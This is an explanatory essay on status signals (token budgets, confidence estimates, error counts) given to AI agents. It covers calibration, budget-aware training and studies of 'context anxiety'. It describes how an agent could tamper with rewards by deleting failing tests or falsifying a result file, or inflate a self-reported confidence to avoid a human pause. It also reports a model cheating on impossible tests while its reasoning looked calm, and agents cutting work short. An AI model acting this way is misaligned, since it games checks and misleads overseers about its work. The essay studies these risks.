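# Giving AI agents explicit signals about their own budget, uncertainty and errors

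## What these signals are and how an agent receives them

A status signal is an explicit statement in an AI agent's input about the agent's own budget, uncertainty or errors. Developers supply these signals because a language model has no built-in way to measure these things, and the text it is working on may not show how much of its budget it has used, how often answers like its current one are right, or how many of its earlier steps went wrong. Ordinary software can measure or estimate these quantities and add them to the model's input.

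Here is an invented example. An agent is repairing a program that prints the wrong date on invoices, and after fifteen steps the end of its input looks like this:

```
step 14   edited dates.py
step 15   ran the test suite: 41 passed, 3 failed
status    tokens used: 61,000 of 100,000
status    estimated chance of success: 0.55
status    failed tests: 3
```

The agent consists of a language model and a harness. The model takes in text and produces text. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as something that, on its own, has no memory from one call to the next and cannot act. The harness is ordinary software that runs the model in a loop. At each step the model receives the conversation so far, including every earlier tool result, and either writes plain text or calls a tool, such as the command that runs the tests. The harness executes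 the call, appends the output to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model calls a finishing tool or the budget runs out. Since the harness already adds text at every step, it can easily include three more lines of status.

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, often a short word or part of one. The context window is all the text the model can refer to while it produces a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for developers who use its Claude models, likens it to working memory. Instructions, tool descriptions, tool results and the model's own reasoning all take up room in it, and the largest Claude windows hold a million tokens. The 100,000 in the log is instead an allowance that somebody chose for this job, and it could be far smaller than the window.

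Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts tasks, some procedure gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes behaviour that led to high rewards more likely. For the invoice agent, the reward might be 1 if every test passes at the end and 0 otherwise.

### Budget, uncertainty and errors

A budget signal gives the state of a limited resource (tokens, tool calls, time or money). *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates internal budgets, which the agent's own computation uses up, from external budgets, which its actions use up. A budget set in money can cover both. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds the price of the tokens to the price of each tool call, so an agent that has used 20 cents' worth of tokens and made thirty searches at a cent each has cost 50 cents. The paper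 distinguishes this cost, which is what the agent actually consumed, from the budget, which is the maximum set beforehand.

The arithmetic of a countdown is simple. In the notation of Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, an agent starts with a total budget B₀, and if bₜ remains before an action aₜ that costs κ(aₜ), then what remains afterwards is

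bₜ₊₁ = bₜ − κ(aₜ).

The invoice agent has 39,000 of its 100,000 tokens left, and a step that uses 4,000 would leave it 35,000. The harness writes the total and the remainder into the text so the agent can consider both the size of its allowance and the fraction left.

What counts against the budget matters more than the subtraction. An agent that makes five calls to other programs from one block of code uses only one step, so it can save steps without saving calls. Rules for counting tokens also differ. Lamb and colleagues count only the tokens an agent generates, whereas Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the documentation of a feature for long jobs, describes a countdown that also includes the results tools send back. Opening a log file of 20,000 tokens would use a fifth of the invoice agent's budget under Anthropic's rule and none of it under Lamb and colleagues' rule. A figure such as "61,000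 tokens used" is therefore hard to interpret without the counting rule.

An uncertainty signal estimates how likely the agent is to be right or to succeed. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) defines confidence as an internal estimate of the probability that a decision is correct. The 0.55 in the log is a confidence figure of this kind for the whole repair. An uncertainty signal can also include several measures. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using the score from a separate checking program, a count of early assumptions that later results have contradicted, and the rate at which the agent uses its budget. Budget figures can therefore contribute to an uncertainty signal, so the kinds of signal overlap in practice. For example, an agent that has used 80% of its tokens on 30% of its task will probably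 not finish within budget.

An error signal records what has gone wrong. Error messages are usually in the context already, because the harness appends a failed command's message like any other output. *DevicesWorld* (2026), a test suite for agents that work across several devices, covers explicit errors in actions, protocols, commands and running programs, all of which enter the agent's later context in this way. The status line then adds a count or a summary. In the invoice log, the three failures appear twice, once in the test output and once in the status block. It also matters whether the line gives the present state or the history, because "Failed tests: 3" will drop to zero if the repair works, while "errors so far: 9" can only grow.

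### Who produces a signal, who reads it, and what depends on it

Two signals with the same wording can have very different effects, depending on where the figure comes from, who acts on it and what happens as a result.

A signal can come from the harness, the model itself or a probe. The harness can measure some things directly, such as token counts and test results. The model can rate its own chances if the harness asks it to. A probe can read a figure from the model's activations, the large arrays of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. Probes can be very simple. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes them as linear or logistic regression models that learn which direction in activation space corresponds to a concept. To build a probe for doubt, a researcher could record the model's activations on a thousand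 questions, mark which answers were wrong, and fit a classifier that predicts the marks from the activations.

A probe can show that a model's activations carry information about doubt without showing that the model's behaviour depends on it. Researchers test for dependence by steering, which means changing the activations along a chosen direction while the model runs and observing the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that such interventions separate features that cause behaviour from those that merely accompany it. To make a direction for confidence, Kumaran and colleagues took 25 questions that a model had answered with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, averaged the activations in each group and subtracted the low-confidence average from the high-confidence one. The model had answered all fifty correctly, so the difference between the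 groups could not simply reflect whether its answers were correct. Adding the resulting vector to the activations pushes the model towards confidence, and subtracting it pushes the model towards doubt.

A signal may go to the agent, to an overseer (the person or separate system that watches the agent and can stop or correct it), or to both. Anthropic's task-budget countdown goes only to the model, and no field the developer receives contains it. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a guide to another Anthropic product, describes a spending limit that comes with a running cost report for the developer's program, so that program can act as an overseer.

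**Does reward or termination depend on it?** An advisory budget is a limit that the agent is asked to respect but that nothing enforces. Anthropic calls its task budgets "a soft hint, not a hard cap", and the model may run over if stopping halfway through an action would do more damage than finishing it. A hard cap is a limit that software enforces, whether or not the agent has been told about it. Avilla's is a hard cap, but sessions can run slightly over it because the platform checks the total between requests to the model. In the guide's demonstration, a session with a ten-cent cap paused at twelve cents.

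Reward can depend on the same measurement. Lamb and colleagues describe several ways to train an agent on a budget. The harness can end the attempt at the limit and reward whatever the agent has achieved by then. It can also let the agent overspend and give zero even for a correct result, or give −1 for any overspending, so that an agent that fails within budget scores higher than one that succeeds by exceeding it.

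Applied to the log, the three questions get different answers for each line, once the set-up behind it is filled in.

The harness counts the tokens and stops the run at 100,000. The agent and the developer both read the count. Unless it interferes with the counter, the agent can only slow the count by using fewer tokens.

The 0.55 looks equally official, but suppose it is the model's own estimate of its chance of success, which the harness asked for and pasted into the status block. Suppose also that the developer reads this figure and has set the harness to pause the run and call a person if it falls below 0.30. Whether the run continues then depends on a number the model can choose, and the model can keep it going by stating 0.31, whatever the true chances are.

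The test program produces the count of failures, and again both the agent and the developer read it. During training, only a run with no failures earns a reward. The agent can lower the count by correcting the date code, but it could also delete the three tests or write "0 failed" into the file from which the harness reads the result. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call both shortcuts reward tampering. Deleting tests changes the procedure that computes the reward, and falsifying the file corrupts the information that the procedure uses. By their definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause it and the event increases its reward. Deleting the tests meets both conditions unless the developer has blocked the agent from doing so.

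An agent can thus benefit both from knowing a signal and from altering it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) treats these as separate properties. A variable has value of information if knowing it before deciding lets an agent achieve a better expected result. Suppose the invoice agent can either rewrite the date module, which works nine times in ten but takes 50,000 tokens, or patch it, which uses few tokens but works half the time. If 39,000 and 80,000 remaining tokens are equally likely and the agent cannot tell which it has, it should patch, for a success rate of 0.5 against 0.45 for rewriting. With a counter, it can patch when it has 39,000 tokens and rewrite when it has 80,000, which raises the success rate by 0.2 to 0.7. An instrumental control incentive exists when the agent can raise its own score by influencing the variable, which depends on how the developer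 has set up the reward.

### When a confidence figure is right

Unlike a token count, a confidence estimate of 0.55 cannot be checked against a single run, because the run only succeeds or fails. Calibration therefore has to be tested over a large number of estimates. Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is actually right. Formally, Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p for every value p that the agent states, where c is the stated confidence and Y is the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong).

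If an agent gives ten answers with 90% confidence and six are right, it is overconfident by 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Expected calibration error extends this measure to answers with different confidence levels. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, find the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. If the same agent also gave ten answers with 50% confidence and got five right, that bin's gap would be zero and the overall error would be 0.15. The result depends somewhat on how many bins the researchers choose.

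The Brier score is the average of (c − Y)² over all answers, so it needs no bins. Lower is better. For the ten answers at 90%, the six right ones contribute 0.01 each and the four wrong ones 0.81 each, which gives (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33.

If the agent had stated 60% for all ten answers, its calibration error would be zero and its Brier score 0.24, but its confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to check. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) stress in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a forecaster who always states the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. The Brier score measures both abilities, because it equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating right answers from wrong ones, plus a term fixed by the overall success rate. For an agent that states 90% every time, the score is 0.09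 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.33. An agent that gave 100% to the six right answers and 0% to the four wrong ones would score 0 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.

An agent's run has many steps, and confidence in each step does not determine confidence in the whole run. The same survey gives an example with two steps that both succeed only if one fair coin lands heads. A confidence of 0.5 in each step is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying the two gives 0.25, but the run succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the product is still 0.25, but the run never succeeds. Multiplication also assumes that one failed step makes the whole run fail, which is wrong for an agent that can repair its mistakes. A confidence signal of "0.55" therefore has to specify whether it refers to the next edit or the finished job.

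### Three views of the practice

Researchers and developers could reasonably take any of three views on giving an agent these signals. The first is that accurate figures let an agent match its effort and stated confidence to its real situation, and make it easier to oversee. The second is that the figures distract or mislead the model, and that a reminder of a limit may set off what is informally called context anxiety. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) studies this behaviour, in which a model dwells on its token limit and may abandon the task with enough tokens left to finish. The third is that agents will manipulate the signals, because any figure that affects an agent's reward, or decides whether its run continues, can lead training to favour agents that change the figure instead of doing the work.

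## The case for telling agents what they have spent and how sure they are

The case for status signals is that the best next action often depends on how much budget is left and how likely the current answer is to be right. An agent that can observe neither has to act the same way in situations that call for different actions, and being better at the task does not solve this. Liu and colleagues write that web-search agents "lack inherent budget awareness". These agents stop once an answer looks sufficient or the search seems stuck, even if most of their budget is unspent.

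*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a game that has two places and a time limit. The agent starts in A, where it can wait for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1. B has no exit, and the agent loses 1 for every step it spends there. If the game lasts ten steps, the best plan is to wait for nine and jump on the tenth, which scores 1. An agent that cannot tell one step from another cannot follow that plan. Jumping straight away scores 1 − 9 = −8, so its best policy is never to jump, which scores 0. Pardo and colleagues call this problem state aliasing, meaning that situations that differ only in the time left look identical to the agent.

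In another of their examples, a car is stuck in a slow queue. At each step it can wait, which moves it forward one place with probability 0.5, or overtake, which moves it forward one place with probability 0.8 but causes a crash with probability 0.1. Suppose the exit is one place ahead. With one step left, overtaking is better (0.8 against 0.5). With two steps left, it is better to wait first and overtake only if that fails, which succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Overtaking at once, and again if the car has not moved, succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. The right action depends on the time left, even though the car's position and the odds are the same in both cases.

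A language model is in a somewhat better position, because it can read its own history. But it cannot work out from that history the size of its budget, which somebody chose and may not have written down, or how much time has passed. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) points out that the same 200 tokens of code might take four seconds on a data-centre chip, eight through a commercial service and twenty on a consumer graphics card. The case for telling a model how many tokens it has used is weaker, since it could in principle count them. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) also reports that models can associate the number of tokens with the passage of time.

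Models have estimated these things badly. Garikaparthi asked four models how long each of 68 tasks would take them. The median estimate was about six times too long for GPT-5 and 3.6 times too long for GPT-4o, and the estimates of two small open models had no significant relationship to the real durations. GPT-5 also seemed to judge by how hard a task looked. On eleven pairs in which the harder-looking task finished sooner, it correctly picked the slower task only twice. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the size of these errors may be out of date.

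Token use is also hard to forecast. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to predict their own token use before starting work. The correlation with actual use was at most 0.39, and every model underestimated. Runs on the same task could differ by up to thirty times in total tokens, so no single forecast made at the start could have been right for all of them. A running count avoids this problem because it records tokens as the agent uses them.

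*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) reports a direct test of the remedy. The researchers told every negotiating agent the total time, and told some of them at each turn how much remained. The agents told the remaining time closed more deals at every deadline. The researchers note that this comparison alone cannot show whether those agents benefited from the information itself or only from being reminded that there was a deadline.

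### Making the budget part of the state

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually describe a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the task is in some state, and the agent's action leads to a new state with certain probabilities and may earn a reward. The state has to contain everything about the past that affects what happens next. If software stops a run at 100,000 tokens, the state has to include the number of tokens used so far as well as the code and the test results, because that number affects whether there is a next step.

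Lamb and colleagues solve this for language-model agents by adding the remaining budget bₜ to the task state sₜ, so the full state is the pair (sₜ, bₜ). The agent chooses an action aₜ using the task description, its history, the total budget and bₜ. The task then moves to sₜ₊₁ as it would without a budget. The harness subtracts the action's cost from bₜ and gives the agent the new figure with its next observation, as the pair (oₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁).

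The invoice agent observes only part of its task. It sees test results and the files it has opened, and has to infer where the bug is, but it sees its exact budget. During training, Lamb and colleagues drew the budget at random and independently of the task, so an agent could not infer its budget from the task.

This formulation builds on older work. A constrained Markov decision process limits the cost of a policy, but the limit has to be set before the problem is solved. *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Boutilier and Lu, 2016) introduced a version in which the policy depends on the available budget, so one solution covers every budget level. The intended use was advertising, where a firm dividing money among many customers needs to know what spending a little more on each would bring. Boutilier and Lu showed that the best achievable value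 never falls as the budget grows, and that each extra unit adds no more than the one before. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to problems where the agent has to learn the rules from experience, including simulated driving.

Both of these models limit expected resource use, which doesn't guarantee that every run stays within budget. Suppose the invoice agent has an average budget of 25,000 tokens and flips a coin to choose between the 50,000-token rewrite, which succeeds 90% of the time, and the patch, which succeeds 50% of the time and is counted here as using no tokens. The agent uses 25,000 tokens on average and succeeds in 70% of runs. But half its runs exceed 25,000 tokens, and a hard cap at that level would cut off every rewrite.

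Later work came closer to setting a limit on each run. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) gives a small example where the right action in one state depends on the budget left, so a policy that considers only the state cannot be optimal. *Welfare Maximization Algorithm for Solving Budget-Constrained Multi-Component POMDPs* (2023) covers problems in which the agent sees only part of the state. Its method adds the cost so far to the state and ends the run before another action could exceed the budget. In Carrara and colleagues' version, the agent chooses the allowance for its next step, whereas in Lamb and colleagues' scheme, the harness calculates the budget figure and the agent can change it only by spending.

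The figure also has to describe a real limit. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot to travel as far as possible in a fixed time, and when it could see the time left, it learned to throw itself forward at the end. That is the best policy if the run stops there, but if the run continued, the robot would be lying on the ground.

### The box-search problem

The argument concerns confidence as well as budget. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) uses a version of a classic puzzle to show how confidence and the penalty for checking combine. One of several boxes contains a prize worth 1. The agent can guess a box, which ends the game, or check a box for the prize. Each check multiplies the eventual winnings by g, a number between 0 and 1. Ding and colleagues compare guessing to fixing a suspected bug straight away, and checking to writing a test first.

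The best strategy comes from working backwards. Let q be the chance that the likeliest box has the prize. Guessing it is worth q. Checking it is worth

g × (q + (1 − q) × V),

where V is the value of playing on as well as possible with the other boxes after the check finds nothing. If only one box is left, V is 1, because the agent knows where the prize is.

Suppose there are three boxes with chances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and g is 0.8. If the agent checks the first box and finds nothing, the chances for the other two become 0.75 and 0.25. Guessing then is worth 0.75, while a second check is worth 0.8 because it would identify the right box, so V is 0.8. Checking at the start is therefore worth 0.8 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.736. Guessing at the start is worth only 0.6, so the agent should check.

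Suppose g is 0.5. After one failed check, a second would be worth only 0.5, so the agent should guess, which makes V 0.75. Checking at the start is worth 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75) = 0.45, which is less than the 0.6 from guessing. The best action differs between the two games even though the agent's beliefs about the boxes are the same.

An agent that knows g also needs to know the chances. If it has to treat the boxes as equally likely, it wins 0.69 on average when g is 0.8, close to the 0.736 it could win if it knew the chances. When g is 0.5, it wins 0.33 instead of 0.6. In this example, knowing the chances helps most when each check takes away more of the reward, because the agent then has to rely on its first guess.

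Ding and colleagues also give a shortcut, which is to guess if the likeliest box's chance, q, is greater than g, and otherwise check. The shortcut gives the right answer in both games, but it is only reliable when q is greater than g. The agent should then guess, because a check can never be worth more than g. When q is below g, checking may still be a mistake. Suppose the chances are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and g is 0.6. After a failed check, a second check is worth 0.6 and a guess is worth 0.5, so V is 0.6. Checking at the start is therefore worth 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.48. Guessing at the start is worth 0.5, so the agent should guess even though q is below g.

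The shortcut is exact with two boxes because one check always locates the prize. With three or more, the agent may need another check, which the shortcut doesn't count. The full backward calculation, which Ding and colleagues also give, does count it. An agent instructed to use the shortcut would sometimes check too much.

The puzzle supplies the chances, but a working agent would need a record of past answers to estimate them, and a single run does not contain one. Ding and colleagues corrected a model's stated confidence using its results on a separate set of questions, which cut the expected calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029. A developer who keeps such records can therefore give the agent a much better calibrated figure than it would produce by itself.

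### Comparing the agent's account with the record

Proponents also argue that the figures make agents easier to oversee, because an overseer can check what an agent reports against what the harness measures. In Garikaparthi's tests of longer jobs, GPT-4o claimed to have taken "30 seconds" on tasks that had run for ten minutes, and nobody could have caught this without a clock outside the model. Bai and colleagues suggest that even an agent's rough forecast of its token use could be used to alert the overseer before an expensive run begins.

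An overseer could make these comparisons without showing the agent anything, so this is mainly an argument for measuring. But a discrepancy is more informative when the agent has seen the figure. An agent that has no clock and gets the time wrong is probably guessing. If the invoice agent was shown that it had used 61,000 tokens but reports 30,000, the developer has a specific fault to investigate.

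The disadvantage of showing an agent its usage count is that it can copy the number, so a correct report is no longer evidence that it could have estimated its usage itself. A developer who wants to test that ability should ask for an estimate before displaying the count.

### Could training make the signals unnecessary?

Agents have much less need for explicit signals when conditions stay the same, because reinforcement learning already penalises bad choices. Agents that waste tokens or guess too early fail more often, so training on task success should teach them good habits. Pardo and colleagues concede that an agent can manage by counting its own steps if the time limit never varies. A coding agent that always has 100,000 tokens might learn a suitable pace in the same way.

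Proponents have a strong reply when the budget varies. Training can only change how an agent responds to the input it receives. If runs with 39,000 and 80,000 tokens left look identical, training can at most teach the agent the best compromise between them. The invoice agent, choosing between a patch and a rewrite, succeeded half the time with that compromise and 70% of the time with a token counter, and further training would not close the gap.

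The reply is weaker for confidence, because an agent could learn from experience how reliable it is. Ding and colleagues argue that models learn this poorly from reward, since a model trained for a long time on a set of questions is more likely to memorise facts than to correct its confidence. In their file-reading task, an agent trained on reward alone always ran a test before trying its code, whatever the relative costs of the two. The experiment used one small model and one training method, so it shows that such learning can fail, but a different method might succeed.

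Agents may also need training to use the signal. Lamb and colleagues found that an agent trained only on task success spent similar amounts at every budget, although its input stated the budget throughout. Stating the budget lets an agent choose well, but training also has to reward it for using that information. Lamb and colleagues combined the countdown with advice on saving resources and did not test the two separately, so their results cannot show how much the countdown itself contributes.

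## The case that the signals disturb the work

Status signals help only if an agent responds sensibly to them. A reminder that its token budget is shrinking could lead an agent to stop early, skip a check or take a shortcut even when it has plenty left. This could happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone.

Suppose the invoice agent has 80,000 tokens left, enough for the 50,000-token rewrite of the date module. If it acts as though it had only 45,000, it will patch the module instead, and its chance of success falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The developer would not notice this from the token count, because the agent finishes well within its budget.

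If an agent uses too few tokens because it misjudges how many remain, a more accurate signal should help. But an agent could also know the correct number and still use too few, and showing it the number may then do harm. Researchers have used the term "context anxiety" for both, although the two problems need opposite remedies.

### Cognition's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5

The term comes from Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin and rebuilt it around Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025), a news article on the model, reports that Cognition's engineers saw it start to summarise its work and make quicker decisions to finish as it neared the end of its context window. Sometimes it cut corners or left a task incomplete when it still had ample room. It consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, though it stated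 its estimates very precisely.

To fix this, Cognition enabled a version of the model with a million-token window but capped its use at 200,000 tokens, so the model never filled more than a fifth of the window it appeared to have. According to Cognition, the shortcuts disappeared.

The model could still use only 200,000 tokens, so the improvement came from the change in its perceived limit. This supports the view that perceived scarcity can harm the work even without a real shortage. But Cognition replaced the model's estimate, which was too low, with a limit that was too high. It did not try correcting the estimate with an accurate count.

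The drawback of this approach is that an agent that appears to have 800,000 tokens left has no reason to prepare for a stop at 200,000, so the harness has to save or summarise the agent's work at the right moment. Anthropic's task budgets instead show the model a countdown. Cognition's account is also a report from engineering practice, with no controlled comparison between a model that saw an accurate count and one that did not.

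Nobody outside Anthropic knows where the habit came from. Sonnet 4.5 also wrote notes to itself in files, and Kellogg (2025), in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, guessed that both habits came from training the model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A model trained in a harness that regularly summarises its history might well start summarising unprompted.

### Giving up on the Tower of Hanoi

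Igbinedion and colleagues presented the first systematic study of context anxiety at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. It used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 4,095 for twelve. The model had to write each move on its own line, so the researchers could calculate the length of a full answer.

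The researchers gave six models 30 problems at each of nine sizes, from 2 to 12 disks, for a total of 1,620 attempts, of which 1,585 were usable after service errors. Another language model then read the reasoning in each attempt and looked for statements that the full answer would be too long or impractical to write out. The researchers called a failure anxiety-driven if the model gave up while claiming not to have enough room, and capability-driven if it tried and got the answer wrong.

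This detector was only moderately reliable. Three people labelled 50 of the reasoning traces using the same instructions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they agreed with each other at 0.48, and a panel of six judge models agreed with their consensus at 0.42. The panel flagged about a fifth of the traces that people had labelled free of anxiety and missed about a fifth of those they had labelled anxious. The instructions also told the judges to count as anxiety any remark that listing the whole answer was impractical. Such a remark might be about the inconvenience of reading 4,095 lines rather than about running out of tokens.

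After each answer, Igbinedion and colleagues showed the model its own solution and asked how many tokens the solution had taken. The estimates were about 24% too high when the reasoning had shown context anxiety and 19% too low when it had not. The researchers suggest that models give up on a solution because they overestimate how many tokens it will take. The models made these estimates after answering, so the estimates cannot have caused a model to stop early, but they could reflect a bias that was already present when the model decided whether to continue.

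Attempts with context anxiety were 15.3 percentage points less accurate than others, after the researchers allowed for the model and the number of disks. When such attempts succeeded, they used about 2,300 more tokens, or 54% more. The researchers repeated the test with the task of finding the shortest path through a grid with obstacles. Attempts with context anxiety were again less accurate, but the successful ones were shorter than the others.

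The models differed greatly in how often they gave up:

| Model | Share of failures that were anxiety-driven | Output limit (tokens) | Length of a 12-disk answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 64,000 | about 102,000 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 60,000 | about 53,000 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 60,000 | about 53,000 |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 128,000 | about 53,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 64,000 | about 102,000 |
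| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 65,536 | about 53,000 |

The last two columns show a problem with the hardest puzzles. Igbinedion and colleagues meant every solution to fit within each model's output limit, but by their own figures a Claude model needs about 25 tokens per move. The 4,095 moves of a 12-disk solution therefore take about 102,000 tokens, far over the limit of 64,000. A Claude model was right if it declined that puzzle because the answer was too long. The answer did fit within the limits of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but it left them fewer than 7,000 tokens for the reasoning that the prompt also asked them to write out.

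The 12-disk puzzles made up a ninth of the problems but about a third of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures. The adjustment for model and puzzle size doesn't fully correct for this, because it assumes that twelve disks are equally hard for every model, and they were impossible for the Claude models. Some of the 15-point loss may therefore come from models that judged their limits correctly.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model Cognition had complained about, rarely gave up here. Writing one long answer differs from working through a long session with a nearly full context window, so a model's behaviour in one may be a poor guide to its behaviour in the other.

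### What an accurate figure would have changed

The prompt gave these models the rules of the puzzle, the number of disks and the format of the answer, but no token limit, so none of them was reacting to a budget notice. A model that tried to stay within its limit had to guess both the limit and the length of the answer.

A harness could have supplied both. At 25 tokens a move, a 10-disk solution takes about 26,000 tokens, so a Claude model told that its limit was 64,000 could have worked out that ten disks would fit and twelve would not. The study did not try this, but it attributes context anxiety to models misjudging how many tokens their work will take, which is a reason to give them accurate figures.

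Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Context Language Models*, tested whether such figures improve a model's estimates. They gave models 50 inputs of varying length and asked how many tokens each contained. With longer inputs, the models tended to repeat particular values, such as 6,200, 9,800 or 10,400, similar to the precise but wrong figures Cognition had noticed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to underestimate how much text it had received, so it would overestimate how much space it had left. Cognition reported the opposite error in Sonnet 4.5.

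The researchers then inserted a true token count a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the input. This improved the estimates, and later counts improved them more. A harness that updates the count at every step should therefore produce better estimates than one that gives it only once at the start. But the test measured only the estimates, and a model with a better estimate could still hurry.

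Igbinedion and colleagues instead tried to change the behaviour by training. They collected solutions to the puzzle from several models, kept the correct ones whose reasoning showed no context anxiety, and trained a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, to imitate the reasoning. To see whether the effect carried over to new puzzle sizes, they trained it on even numbers of disks and tested it on odd ones. The rate of detected anxiety fell from 28% to 12% with five disks and from 63% to 34% with seven.

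Such a drop could mean only that the model had stopped using the phrases the detector looked for, so accuracy is the better test. With five disks, the trained model solved 25 of 30 puzzles, compared with 23 before training. A version trained on all the correct solutions, including those with anxious reasoning, solved only 14. Removing the anxious examples therefore made a large difference, although the gain over the untrained model was small. On the smallest grids in the shortest-path problem, training raised the model's score from 1 correct answer in 30 to 9. The version trained on all the correct solutions got 7, so most of that gain did not depend on removing the anxious examples.

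### Summarising with most of the window free

Better evidence of over-reaction comes from an experiment in which models could see how full their context was. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) studied compaction, which means replacing part of an agent's history with a summary to free up room. The harness usually does this automatically when the context reaches a certain size. In this experiment, the model could decide when to compact and what to summarise. It had a live indicator of how much context it had used, an instruction to consider compacting only at 85%, and a warning when the limit was close.

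With the instruction, most models waited until they had used nearly 85% of the budget before compacting. Without it, some compacted far earlier. With a budget of 128,000 tokens, Kimi K3 typically made its first summary at 29% of the budget instead of 84%, which left about 91,000 tokens unused. With a budget of 256,000 tokens, DeepSeek V4 Pro's first summary moved from 83% to 40%. Claude Opus 5.5 almost never compacted with the instruction but did so regularly without it, starting at a median of 16% with a budget of 128,000 tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol changed less than the others.

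Early summaries can lose details that the agent needs later. With budgets of 128,000 tokens or more, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower without the instruction than when the harness handled compaction. That is about seven of the test's 90 questions on US government finances, and Devoto and colleagues caution that small differences may not be significant. GPT and Opus showed no comparable loss.

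A small context can also be an advantage, and compacting early is a mistake only if the agent needed something the summary left out. With a budget of 32,000 tokens, Kimi processed 41% fewer input tokens when it managed its own context than when the harness managed it, and scored slightly higher (43% against 41%).

Devoto and colleagues call early compaction "context anxiety", following the Tower of Hanoi study, but misjudgement of the remaining budget is a less likely explanation here. The researchers describe removing only the instruction, so the models presumably still had the live indicator, which showed that most of their budget was free. They lacked advice on what to do at a given level. If that is right, one sentence of guidance largely prevented the wasteful early compaction that an accurate figure alone had not.

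The experiment had no version without the indicator, so it cannot show that the indicator caused the early summaries. The habit may instead come from training. Kimi K3's developers gave a reward of −1 to attempts that exceeded a token budget, a penalty similar to one that Lamb and colleagues describe. Devoto and colleagues suggest that such penalties may teach a model to save tokens even when it has plenty of space.

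The warning near the limit also produced something like the rushed endings in Cognition's report. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 usually acknowledged its first warning and answered straight away, while the other three models mostly compacted and carried on. Opus also scored lower at small budgets when it managed its own context than when the harness did. This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that a budget signal cut work short, but again there were no runs without the warning. Opus compacted in only 4% of tasks, and a model that doesn't compact can do little except answer when its context is nearly full.

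### The "desperate" direction

The most striking evidence that these signals disturb the work comes from a model's activations. For Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They then fed the stories back to the model and used its recorded activations to find a direction in activation space for each emotion word. Anthropic states that none of this shows whether the model feels anything.

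In one long coding session, the direction for "desperate" became active when the model remarked on how fast it was using up its token budget. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave the model coding tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. One asked for a function that sums a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The "desperate" direction became more active after each failed attempt and peaked when the model considered cheating. The model then found a shortcut that worked only because all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and the activity subsided once the tests passed.

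Steering showed that the direction affects behaviour. When the researchers steered the model towards "desperate", it cheated more often on impossible tasks like this one, and when they steered it towards "calm", it cheated less. In some of the "desperate" runs, the model cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical, so an overseer reading that reasoning would have seen no sign of pressure.

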